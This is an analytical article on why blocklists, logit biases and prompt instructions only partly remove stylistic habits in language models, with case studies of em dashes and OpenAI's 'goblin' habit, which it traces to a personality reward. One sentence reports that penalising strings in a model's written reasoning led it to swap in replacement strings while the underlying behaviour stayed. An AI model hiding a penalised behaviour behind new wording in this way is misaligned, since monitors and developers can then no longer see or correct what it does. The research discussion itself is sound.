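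Their control experiment is more relevant to a list of stylistic tics. Yu and colleagues also banned random ordinary words such as "near", "value" and "first", which have no special connection with reflection. Accuracy fell below that of the unrestricted model in six of the eight combinations. For instance, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.4 percentage points on GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems.

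### Learning a bias from rewards

If a fixed bias can alter accuracy by accident, a developer might also be able to raise accuracy on purpose. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, tried this with a bias for every token in the vocabulary. They collected the biases in a single list, *δ*, and added it to the model's logits ℓ at every step, whatever the prompt:

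$$\pi_\delta(y \mid \text{context}) = \text{softmax}\big(\ell(\text{context}) + \delta\big)_y$$

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the list has about 128,000 entries. To set them, Cohen and colleagues had the unmodified model answer each problem in a training set many times and marked every answer right or wrong. For MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, they collected 64 answers per problem and sampled 128 positions in each. They then gave every token *y* a score:

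$$\hat Z(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{positions}} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{token is } y\}\;\mathbf{1}\{\text{answer is correct}\}}{\pi_0(y \mid \text{context})}$$

*M* is the total number of sampled positions, and π₀ is the probability that the model originally gave the token. Each appearance in a correct answer raises a token's score, and dividing by π₀ keeps common tokens from scoring higher merely because they are common. In effect, the score estimates how often the model would reach a correct answer if someone inserted the token *y* at a random point. The bias is the logarithm of this score plus a small constant, minus the average over the vocabulary. The constant keeps a token with little evidence from getting an extreme value.

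One fixed list would be ideal only if each token helped or hurt by the same relative amount in every context. This can't hold in mathematics, where the digit 7 is right in one place and wrong in another. Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement when the condition holds approximately, but the proof requires a bounded reward. In their accuracy runs, a wrong answer gets a reward of minus infinity, so the bound doesn't apply and only the measured results support the method there.

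On 5,000 MATH problems, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, a small but credible gain given the margin of error of about 1.3 points on each figure. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose more, from 22.2% to 28.9%, but this gain is much less certain because it amounts to three more correct answers on only 45 questions.

The bias, a fixed list of numbers, seems to help with mathematics mostly by keeping the model on the problem and ending the answer at the right point. It supplies no mathematical knowledge. Cohen and colleagues examined which tokens the bias made more or less likely when the model wrote them, and found that it promoted 137 and suppressed 5,602. The strongest promotions included the marker that ends a text and the word "Problem", which their system used as a signal to stop. The strongest suppressions included "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which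 tend to begin a new exercise or a page of teaching material.

Cohen and colleagues also learned a bias that rewards short answers. It cut Llama's average answer on MATH from 941 tokens to 864 and strongly suppressed the word "Check", among others. They warn that such a bias can remove useful verification along with the padding. The bias also picked up accidental patterns in the data, such as the token it promoted most, "Personal", which was probably left over from scraped web pages.

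A stylistic blocklist of single tokens is mathematically the same kind of list, with most entries at zero and the rest chosen by taste. A developer may want to ban "however" or "let me check" because they are tiresome, but those words can also affect how long the model works on a problem and whether it catches a mistake. A developer who bans them should measure accuracy on real tasks as well as how often the words appear.

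## Telling the model to avoid a phrase

A developer who can't run the Antislop sampler can still ask the model to avoid a phrase. The request usually goes into the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It becomes part of the context, so unlike a logit bias, it can affect *h*.

An instruction can cover a whole construction by describing it. "Don't reject a claim that nobody has made" applies whatever X and Y are in "not X but Y". It still allows contrasts that correct a real mistake, which a search pattern can't distinguish from the unwanted ones.

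The drawback is that an instruction has no fixed strength, because its effect depends on the model and the context. One way to express that effect is as the logit bias that would have produced it:

$$b_{\text{eff}} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here *p*₀ is the probability of a token without the instruction and *p*₁ is its probability with the instruction. A negative value means the instruction worked, zero means it had no effect, and a positive value means it backfired.

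An instruction also works only while it is in the context. It doesn't change the weights, so the habit returns at full strength in the next conversation without it. Boggia calls prompting the least robust of the remedies he surveys because it leaves the trained tendency in place.

### One line of instruction in Italian

Boggia's own test shows that a single line can still do a lot. He had the three sizes of Claude write speeches, promotional copy and argumentative essays in Italian, on four topics each. Every model wrote each text twice, once from a neutral prompt and once from the same prompt with one line added. The line asked for affirmative writing and listed forms to avoid, such as *Non è X. È Y* ("It isn't X. It's Y"). This produced 72 texts, or 12 per genre in each condition, with the following densities per 10,000 words:

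| Genre | Neutral prompt | With the instruction | Reduction | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

The result for argument is the most secure because it would remain statistically significant after correcting for the three tests. The result for oratory would not, and the drop in promotional text could easily be due to chance.

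Boggia concludes that the instruction brings the models back to roughly the human rate, which he puts at about 14 contrasts per 10,000 words for Italian oratory and 12 for argument. The models' averages are close to those rates, but the individual models' rates are not. By Boggia's standard, the instruction overcorrected Sonnet and Opus, which fell to zero, and undercorrected Haiku, whose rate only about halved. If the three models wrote similar amounts, Haiku still used about 33 contrasts per 10,000 words in speeches and 52 in essays.

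The zeros are also somewhat uncertain, because each comes from only 12 texts and Boggia's detector would miss most forms of contrast that his instruction didn't list.

Boggia also tried giving the instruction after drafting, in a second pass that rewrote each draft affirmatively. This cut the density of contrasts from 59.9 to zero. Without any instruction, generating six drafts and keeping the one with the fewest contrasts cut it to 20.9. These figures are rough because he used only two prompts per genre and ran no significance tests. Rewriting also requires another call to the model for every answer, and it overcorrects as the instruction did with Sonnet and Opus.

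### Whether naming a phrase makes it more likely

Boggia's instruction had to name the forms it prohibited, and some researchers worry that this can backfire. People who are told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, which psychologists call ironic rebound. Something similar could happen in a language model, because a word already in the context often becomes more likely to appear again.

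Paech and colleagues write, when introducing their sampler, that telling a model to avoid listed words has limited effect and may backfire, but they didn't include prompting in their comparison of methods. Their evidence is an earlier experiment by Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*.

Castricato and colleagues wrote conversations that tended to lead to a particular topic, then told the chatbot in its system prompt to avoid that topic and discuss an alternative. In their example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities mustn't discuss American ones. GPT-4 judged how often the replies mentioned the forbidden topic:

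| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Only the smallest model mentioned the topic more often when told not to, by just 3 points with a reported uncertainty of 1.3. GPT-4 mentioned it about 60% less often. So even in 2024, the main problem was that weaker models didn't follow the instruction. The test was harder in one respect than asking a model to avoid a phrase, because in some conversations the user asked directly about the forbidden topic.

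Castricato and colleagues then showed that models can learn to follow such instructions. They used DPO to train the two OpenHermes models on pairs of replies, one that mentioned the forbidden topic and a revision that didn't. When told to avoid a topic, the trained models mentioned it in 17% and 15% of replies, even though the test topics had not appeared in training. Without the instruction, both still mentioned it in 34%, so the training had made the instruction more effective without changing the models' default behavior.

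Later tests have had mixed results. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report rebound in most of the nine open models they tested. They told each model not to mention a word, then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. Their main measure compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after the longest added texts, where they assume the instruction has lost its effect.

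This comparison can't show that the instruction backfired. A word may be more likely soon after the instruction simply because it appeared recently, and a developer needs to know whether it would have been less likely with no instruction. Several of the nine models were also base models, such as GPT-2 Small, which aren't trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, showed minimal or even negative rebound.

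Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made the more useful comparison, with and without the instruction, on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He gave it 2,500 prompts that called for a single word, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use the expected word. He took 16 answers per prompt and related the results to *P*₀, the probability that the model would give the word without the instruction:

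$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when *P*₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The instruction's effect also varied greatly between prompts. For prompts with a *P*₀ of at least 0.8, Rana counted the instruction as successful if the model's most likely answer avoided the word. In the successes, the instruction lowered the average probability of the word's first token from 0.93 to 0.22, roughly the effect of a logit bias of −3.9. In the failures, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.86, equivalent to a bias of about −0.9.

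Rana also found that the instruction sometimes backfired, raising the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, or about one prompt in six overall. Among prompts with a *P*₀ below 0.2, the increases in the failures were large enough to cancel the small decreases in the successes, so the instruction had no effect on average.

That could make verbal habits harder to remove, since a stock contrast usually has only a small chance of starting at any given point. But every forbidden word in Rana's test was the right answer to a question, so if the model would not have produced the answer on its own, the instruction may have supplied it. Telling a model to avoid "delve" doesn't supply an answer, so backfiring may be rarer with habits of style.

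Figures from the first version of Rana's paper are best ignored. He found several errors in it, including a faulty measure of *P*₀, and reran all the experiments.

### Instructions compared with bans

Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without using the most obvious related words, provides a test with longer answers. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models play it in Italian with 194 cards from the board game. Google's gemma-3-4b avoided the forbidden words in only 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't list them, and in 91.2% when it did. The forbidden words are the ones a description would most naturally include, so if naming words generally made a model use them, the effect should have appeared in this game.

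Reasoning before the answer made the instruction more effective. GPT-OSS-20B followed the rules in 97.4% of cases when it reasoned first and in 72.2% when it didn't. When it reasoned, its only errors were using other forms of the listed words, which the prompt had also told it to avoid.

Candussio and colleagues also tried two kinds of ban. One blocked every token that matched the stem of a forbidden word. The other let the model finish a word, checked its stem and went back if it matched, much like the Antislop sampler. The table gives the share of descriptions that kept to the rules:

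| Model | Instruction | Token ban | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The bans did better except when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned first. In almost all the failures under a ban, the description contained the target word itself, which also loses the game. The bans didn't cover that word, and the prompt didn't explicitly prohibit it.

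Following the instruction may also have made the descriptions less informative. Candussio and colleagues had a model read each of gemma's descriptions and checked whether the start of the target word was among its ten likeliest guesses. When gemma was the guesser, this happened for 17.0% of descriptions written under the going-back ban and 11.3% of those written under the instruction. The difference is only about 11 cards, so it could be chance, but Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instructed model becomes too cautious and writes vague clues. A developer should check whether a model that avoids a phrase also leaves out useful content.

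On this evidence, telling a model to avoid a phrase usually makes it use the phrase less, though the instruction still backfires in a minority of cases in small models. Boggia's evidence is the best for more capable models, since Sonnet and Opus stopped using the listed contrasts altogether. He doesn't give their version numbers, so we don't know which releases he used.

Rana suggests avoiding the problem by describing a category of words or asking for what is wanted instead, but he didn't test this. In a single line, Boggia both asked for affirmative writing and listed the forms to avoid, so his experiment can't show which part produced the result. Testing the two parts separately would take little effort.

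### ChatGPT and the em dash

The best-known deployed case is ChatGPT's use of em dashes. Custom instructions are a personal setting for preferences that should apply across conversations. ChatGPT would keep using em dashes even when users' custom instructions told it not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when given that instruction.

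OpenAI confirmed the improvement in a post on Threads. heise online's *Sam Altman* points out that ChatGPT can still use em dashes by default, so the change helps only people who ask ChatGPT to avoid them. Where they ask may also matter, since Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* warns that a request in an ordinary message may not work.

A developer can spare users this effort by putting the request in the system prompt, as OpenAI did when it told Codex, its coding tool, not to bring up goblins. OpenAI left the choice about em dashes to each user. The model follows the instruction better but keeps its default behaviour, a result similar to what Castricato and colleagues achieved with training. Altman didn't explain in his post how OpenAI did it.

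His post also gives no figure for how often ChatGPT now complies. This would be easy to measure, because a program can count em dashes without error. A tester could send the same prompts with the setting on and off, then repeat the test with the request made in an ordinary message instead. Long conversations would need a separate check, since a model that complies in its first reply may not in its twentieth.

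## How a blocked habit returns in other words

When a ban removes a word from the choices at one step, the other options that suited the context become more likely. The model may then write a variant of the banned word, a synonym, or different wording that makes the same rhetorical move. Blocklists differ in which of these they can catch.

A list of exact words that bans "delve" will miss "delving" unless someone has entered that form too. A program that strips endings before comparing words will catch it. Candussio and colleagues used this method for the bans they tried in the Taboo game.

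If the model switches to a synonym such as "explore", stripping word endings won't catch it. The developer can add "explore" to the list of blocked words, but that makes the next synonym more likely and removes a word with many ordinary uses.

A rhetorical move is even harder to block. A search pattern for "This is not X. It is Y" will match Dolan's example of the stock contrast, "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." But the model could write "Calling this a course would undersell it" and then bring in the journey as before. The reader gets the same idle contrast without the word "not". The developer can add a pattern for that form once somebody notices it, but no list covers forms nobody has thought of. A person or another model has to catch those by judging what the sentence does.

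### Banned words in machine translation

The clearest counts of returning words come from older work on translation. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) had a model translate English news into Czech, where most words take many endings. After the model translated each sentence freely, they listed the words in its translation that a human translator hadn't used, then had it translate the sentence again with that list as part of the input. The model had learned from training examples to avoid the words on such a list.

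Jon and colleagues found that the model avoided only 66% of the banned words in its second translation. A search for the exact words found 9% of them, which would suggest that the model had avoided 91%. But when the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form and searched again, they found another 25% in a different form. The 66% figure may still be slightly too high, because the same check found only 96% of the listed words in the unrestricted translations, which contained all of them.

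In a sentence about a musician's lyrics, the model had to avoid eight words. Four returned with different endings, and a fifth, *diskusi* ("discussion"), returned as *diskuzi*, an alternative spelling. In another sentence, the model put a quotation mark before a banned word. This changed how the tokenizer split the word, so its tokens no longer matched those on the list. Systems that scan the text itself, such as the Antislop sampler, avoid this tokenization problem.

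Jon and colleagues tried to stop the variants by training a second model on lists of stems, which are words without their endings. The table shows what happened to the banned words under each kind of list:

| List given to the model | Returned in the same form | Returned in another form | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full words | 9% | 25% | 66% |
| Stems | 22% | 17% | 61% |

The stems reduced the number of variants, but exact repeats more than doubled, so the model avoided fewer of the listed words overall. Its translations also matched the human translations less closely.

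These figures come from a model trained to follow a list of words to avoid, which is closer to giving an instruction than to applying a logit bias. Jon and colleagues also tested a hard ban, which discarded any candidate translation as soon as it completed a listed word. Counting matches regardless of capitalisation, they found that 5% of the listed words still appeared in a smaller set of 50 sentences. Capital letters and unusual token splits probably explain most of these, because the ban matched only the exact tokens on its list. They counted other inflected forms only for the model trained to follow lists, so their results don't show how many such forms got past the hard ban.

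Czech makes it unusually easy for a blocked habit to return, because its verbs have many more forms than English verbs. The English verb "delve" has only four, which a developer can list in a minute.

Synonyms are a larger problem, and translation researchers sometimes ban words to produce them. In an example from Jon and colleagues, banning "dodge" should turn "He dodged the ball" into "He avoided the ball". They also penalised the content words of the model's first translation and compared the new versions with up to 1,000 human translations of each sentence, using BLEU, which measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. A mild penalty removed 27% of the penalised words and lowered the BLEU score only from 46.5 to 46.0. The strongest penalty removed 70% of the words and lowered the score to 26.8.

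Some of the missing words must have reappeared with different endings, because this count covered only exact forms. Still, the model could evidently replace a good share of its vocabulary before the bans began to damage the translation. The same would probably be true of a stylistic blocklist, since most of the words people complain about have substitutes.

### Checking without "wait"

A model that can't use a word can still express its meaning with a synonym. Researchers can use reasoning models to test whether an activity also survives when the words that accompany it are blocked, because "wait" and "hmm" often appear when a model visibly goes back over its work. They can block those words and check whether the model still goes back over its work.

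Yu and colleagues did this with the two small DeepSeek models whose accuracy they had measured under a ban. They had GPT-5.4-mini sort the responses by whether the model checked its work before reaching an answer, afterward, at both points or not at all. Actions such as recalculating a step or trying a second method counted as checking, but phrases that merely expressed doubt or confidence did not.

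Much of the checking continued after the words were blocked. On the GSM8K maths problems, almost all of the larger model's responses that had contained a check still contained one under the ban. In one response to a problem about apples, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350. The blocklist also included "I", which may be why the model described 170 as the answer "given by the assistant".

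Yu and colleagues also tried asking the models to avoid the same words and use formal, objective language. On GSM8K, this removed the check from many of the larger model's responses. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, it sometimes made "wait" more frequent. The instruction could therefore remove checking that the ban mostly left in place, but unlike the ban, it did not reliably remove the words. A developer who judged the two methods by counting "wait" would misjudge how each had affected the model's reasoning.

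Yu and colleagues warn that the judge may have its own biases, and they tested only two models from one family. The smaller model also did less checking on hard competition problems when asked to avoid the words. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of saying the same thing, which is plausible, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Whether a ban appears to work also depends on how the habit is counted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a study of self-reflection in reasoning models, identifies reflection by searching for 17 terms, including "wait", "recheck" and "think again". In DeepSeek-R1's output, "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the detections, so it is a convenient marker when the model is unrestricted. If "wait" were banned, the same search could find almost no reflection even though the model kept checking its work in words that aren't on the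 list, for example by saying that it had misunderstood something.

Wang and colleagues banned "wait" and similar words to shorten reasoning. In one case they describe, the ban seems to have kept the useful checks and removed the needless ones. Without the ban, Qwen3-32B worked through essentially the same algebra five times on a competition problem. With the ban, it rejected an invalid solution as soon as it appeared and tested the remaining one in both original equations. They chose this single example as an illustration, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

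The ban reduced accuracy more in three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating another model's written working, a method called distillation. Their accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and by more than 12 on the harder AIME 2025. The 32-billion-parameter model, which had learned through reinforcement learning, lost little or no accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method and conclude that the distilled models could no longer check their work properly. But the distilled models were also smaller, so size could be the reason.

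A blocked activity doesn't always come back in full. These models became less accurate without "wait", so they lost more than a word. Rhetorical habits may follow the same pattern, in which case a ban on the stock contrast would remove some contrasts for good and move others into new wording. The proportion would have to be measured for each model. Penalising particular strings in a model's written reasoning has also led the model to use replacement strings while the underlying behaviour stayed.

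### Old markers fade and new ones appear

Something similar seems to have happened on a much larger scale in commercial models. Druck and his colleagues at Graphite compared 10,000 human articles, all from before ChatGPT, with 90,000 written by models. They searched for "tells", which they define as words, phrases and sentence frames that a model uses at least twice as often as people do. They separately tracked eleven markers that readers already associate with chatbots, such as formulaic endings and certain well-known words.

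The average strength of those eleven markers fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. GPT-6 Astra, the model with the twelvefold overuse of corrective phrasing, used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers. But it had around 3,700 tells in total, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

Only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. This figure makes the turnover look larger than it was because it is a share of the combined list. If the two models had nearly equal totals, about 2,300 of Astra's tells were already in Sol's writing and about 1,400 were new. For example, Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

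Anthropic's Claude changed in a similar way. Druck and his colleagues reported in an update of 1 October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 used em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5 but had only 4% fewer tells. "Is genuinely" became 26 times rarer, while "can help you" became eight times more common. The model still used contrasts frequently, including "rather than simply" at 32 times the human rate.

Graphite sells search marketing, so a widely shared study of AI writing is good publicity for it, but others can download the articles and counts to check them. A journalistic study by The Economist, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *How to spot AI writing*, found much the same using a different method. The magazine had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its own articles from summaries, then compared them with the originals. "Delve" no longer appeared, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer em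 dashes than any other writer in the comparison. ChatGPT and Claude still used devices such as "not X but Y" more often than people did.

The Economist concludes that each update makes AI writing more like human prose, but Graphite finds this for Claude and not for GPT. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports Graphite's measure of how far a model's word frequencies differ from those of human writers. It fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, and rose from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for Astra. The two studies used different models, prompts and human texts, so each finding could be correct for its own material.

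Counts by Zamaraeva and colleagues in English and by Peng and colleagues in Mandarin confirm that recent models have a strong corrective habit. But each study covers only one construction, so neither can confirm that thousands of other phrases have appeared and disappeared between versions.

### Whether the new markers are substitutes

A new model version's favourite phrases may not come from the same dispositions as the old ones. Nothing public shows which of the well-known markers, if any, developers deliberately suppressed, though Druck told Franzen his guess is that they have targeted tests and try to remove certain things. A new version also comes with new training data, example responses and rewards, and any of these could create favourite phrases unrelated to the old ones.

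The way people choose markers would produce much of Graphite's pattern even without suppression. The eleven well-known markers became well known because earlier models overused them. If each new version overused a random set of phrases, those eleven would tend to become less common, just as last year's hottest towns would tend to be cooler this year. A fresh search of the newest model's writing would still find new markers, because it picks out whatever phrases that model overuses.

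The cut-off for counting a phrase as a tell makes turnover look higher than it is. A phrase that rises from 1.9 to 2.1 times the human rate counts as a new tell, although its use has barely changed. Some of Astra's roughly 1,400 new tells may be phrases like this.

Random change is a poor explanation for the em dash, though. Claude's rate fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5, a nearly 200-fold drop in one version. Such a large drop in a notorious marker suggests that Anthropic targeted it, either directly or through a broader style rule. But even if Anthropic did suppress the dash, that wouldn't show that the new phrases replaced it.

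A substitute has to serve the same purpose as the wording it replaces. A writer who gives up the dash can use a comma, a semicolon, brackets or a word such as "and". The Economist found that models use fewer commas and semicolons than people and hardly any brackets, but that "and" is the word they overuse most. "And" may have replaced some dashes, but this is only a possibility because the magazine didn't count the same punctuation in each model before and after its dashes declined. "Can help you" is a much less likely substitute for "is genuinely", because it describes a benefit rather than adding emphasis.

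The contrast is a better candidate for a substitute. A model that loses the dash from "not a course — a journey" can use a comma or a full stop and keep the contrast, with its disposition unchanged. But this explains only why the contrast survived. To explain Astra's twelvefold overuse of the contrast as a substitute, someone would have to show that suppressing something else made it more frequent.

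Graphite counted 3,746 tells in Claude Opus 4, 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5, a fall of about a third. This decline is also hard to reconcile with one-for-one replacement of suppressed phrases, which would have kept the total roughly level. The total did stay roughly level between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Because the count gives rare and very common phrases equal weight, a few frequent substitutes could still have replaced many rarer phrases.

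A controlled comparison would separate the two explanations. A developer could give two copies of one model the same further training but penalise only one copy for using the listed markers. Phrases that become more common in both copies result from the new training, while those that become more common only in the penalised copy result from the suppression. The latter are substitutes if they also appear where the old wording would have appeared and serve the same purpose. Yu and colleagues' experiment was close to this design, because the same model answered the same problems with and without the ban. Graphite compared different models, and everything about the training may have changed between them.

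A developer's own records could also help, because companies usually save copies of a model at intervals during training and know when they introduced a penalty. If Astra's corrective framing was already frequent before any penalty on other markers began, it can't have started as a substitute for them. If the framing became more frequent soon after a penalty began, and increased more where the penalty was stronger, substitution would be the better explanation.

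## Tracing a habit to the training that produced it

A developer can search its training records for the origin of a habit, but outsiders usually can't. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, whatever the subject. GPT-5.5 recommended camera equipment to one user "if you want filthy neon sparkle goblin mode", according to *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), a reposted news report. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced the habit to a single reward.

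### Where the goblins were

In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

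Mentions rose more steeply with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI split ChatGPT's responses by personality, a setting that changes the model's tone through instructions in the system prompt. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

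OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the uneven spread alone couldn't show that training was responsible. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose that personality may talk about fantasy games more than other users do.

The growth between versions is better evidence. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives OpenAI's figures for the change in "goblin" mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4:

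| Personality | Change | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 40 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

Unless OpenAI rewrote the Nerdy prompt between the two versions, the prompt can't explain a fortyfold rise. Something in the model had changed.

### Which reward favoured them

OpenAI suspected the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to follow personality instructions. It had Codex compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. Keeping to the same task matters because some tasks earn higher scores than others, and some naturally call for creatures. For each reward and each dataset, the comparison amounts to an uplift:

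$$U = \bar r_{\text{with creature}} - \bar r_{\text{without creature}}$$

where each *r̄* is an average score. One reward stood out, the one that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets.

Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word. OpenAI could have isolated it by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in each response and scoring the response again. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how many points the word added to a score.

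Training would make mentions of goblins more frequent whether the reward favoured them specifically or favoured playfulness in general, but the right fix depends on which it was. If the reward favoured playfulness, it could still promote some other whimsical word after goblins were penalised.

### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. To see whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

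This points to a common cause. Suppose training raises the chance that the model mentions a goblin from 1% to 5% with the prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.05% without it. Both rates have grown fivefold, which for a rare word means that training added about 1.6 to its logit in both conditions. The two conditions share the same weights, so a change learned in one can easily carry over to the other.

The change was less even in the released models, where mentions of goblins became 40 times as common under the Nerdy personality but only 1.6 times as common under the default one. Other stages of training may have limited the habit in some settings, and the model versions differ in many ways besides this reward. OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures.

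It does offer a second route by which the habit could spread, a feedback loop between reinforcement learning and SFT:

1. The reward favours playful responses.
2. Some of the high-scoring responses mention goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the responses it writes during training.
4. Some of those responses become examples for SFT.
5. The model imitates the examples and mentions goblins more often still.

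Imitation makes a habit more common only when the training examples overrepresent it. If 1% of a model's responses mention goblins, training on a random sample of them should leave the rate near 1%. But if the developer keeps only high-scoring responses, and 2% of those mention goblins, imitation moves the rate towards 2%. A second round with the same selection would move it towards 4%. The examples may also lack the Nerdy prompt, in which case training on them would make the model more likely to mention goblins in ordinary conversation.

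OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. The search doesn't show how many of the examples an earlier model had written, or how much they contributed to the habit.

GPT-5.5 is further evidence that the habit had spread. OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. According to the reposted news report, the evaluation website Arena.ai also found an increase, especially when the model wasn't in its high-thinking mode.

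### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring the personality removed the prompt under which goblins were most common, but it didn't change the model's weights.

OpenAI also changed the training by removing the reward signal that favoured creature words and filtering out training data that contained them. Removing the reward directly corrects a root cause. The filter also changes what later models learn, but it works from a list of words, so it has some of the faults of a blocklist. It can discard a sensible answer about pigeons and keep a response that shows the same habit with an unlisted creature.

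Both measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes in full, tells the model not to mention six named creatures, or any other animal or creature, unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* points out that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

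The instruction suppresses the habit but leaves GPT-5.5 with whatever it learned from the reward and the data. OpenAI published a command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from Codex's instructions and starts Codex with the rest. Anyone could measure how much the instruction reduces the habit by running the same tasks with and without those lines.

### Gaps in the goblin case

OpenAI's evidence is consistent. The words clustered under one personality, that personality's reward gave them higher scores, and mentions rose during training with that reward. But OpenAI's post describes no controlled retraining, such as training two copies of a model and using the Nerdy reward for only one. Adding the reused responses to the SFT data of only some copies would show how much the feedback loop contributed.

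The post also gives increases and shares but no absolute rates. A rise of 175% could take "goblin" from one response in a million to fewer than three, which users would hardly notice, or from one in a hundred to nearly three, which they would soon tire of.

OpenAI also does not say why the model first mentioned goblins. A reward can only reinforce something the model already writes, so the model must have mentioned them occasionally before the Nerdy reward was applied. Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year before OpenAI published its explanation, and OpenAI concedes that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. The reward may therefore have amplified a small existing habit.

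The most useful missing figure is how often goblins come up in the output of a model that OpenAI trained entirely after removing the reward and filtering the data. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. Until someone publishes such a count, there is better evidence that the reward caused the habit than that these changes to training fix it.

### Comparing base and tuned models

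Researchers outside a company can't inspect the rewards it used in training, but if it has released both a base model and a tuned version, they can compare the two to see which habits appeared during tuning. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, made this comparison for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They gave each model about 500 words of a human text, had it write 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human had written next. The texts ranged from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and every model produced usable output for 8,290 of them.

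Reinhart and colleagues found that the tuned models, including two from OpenAI, used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. An example is "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". The Llama base models used these clauses, and most of the other grammatical features in the study, at rates much closer to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones, so the differences don't seem to come from a lack of ability.

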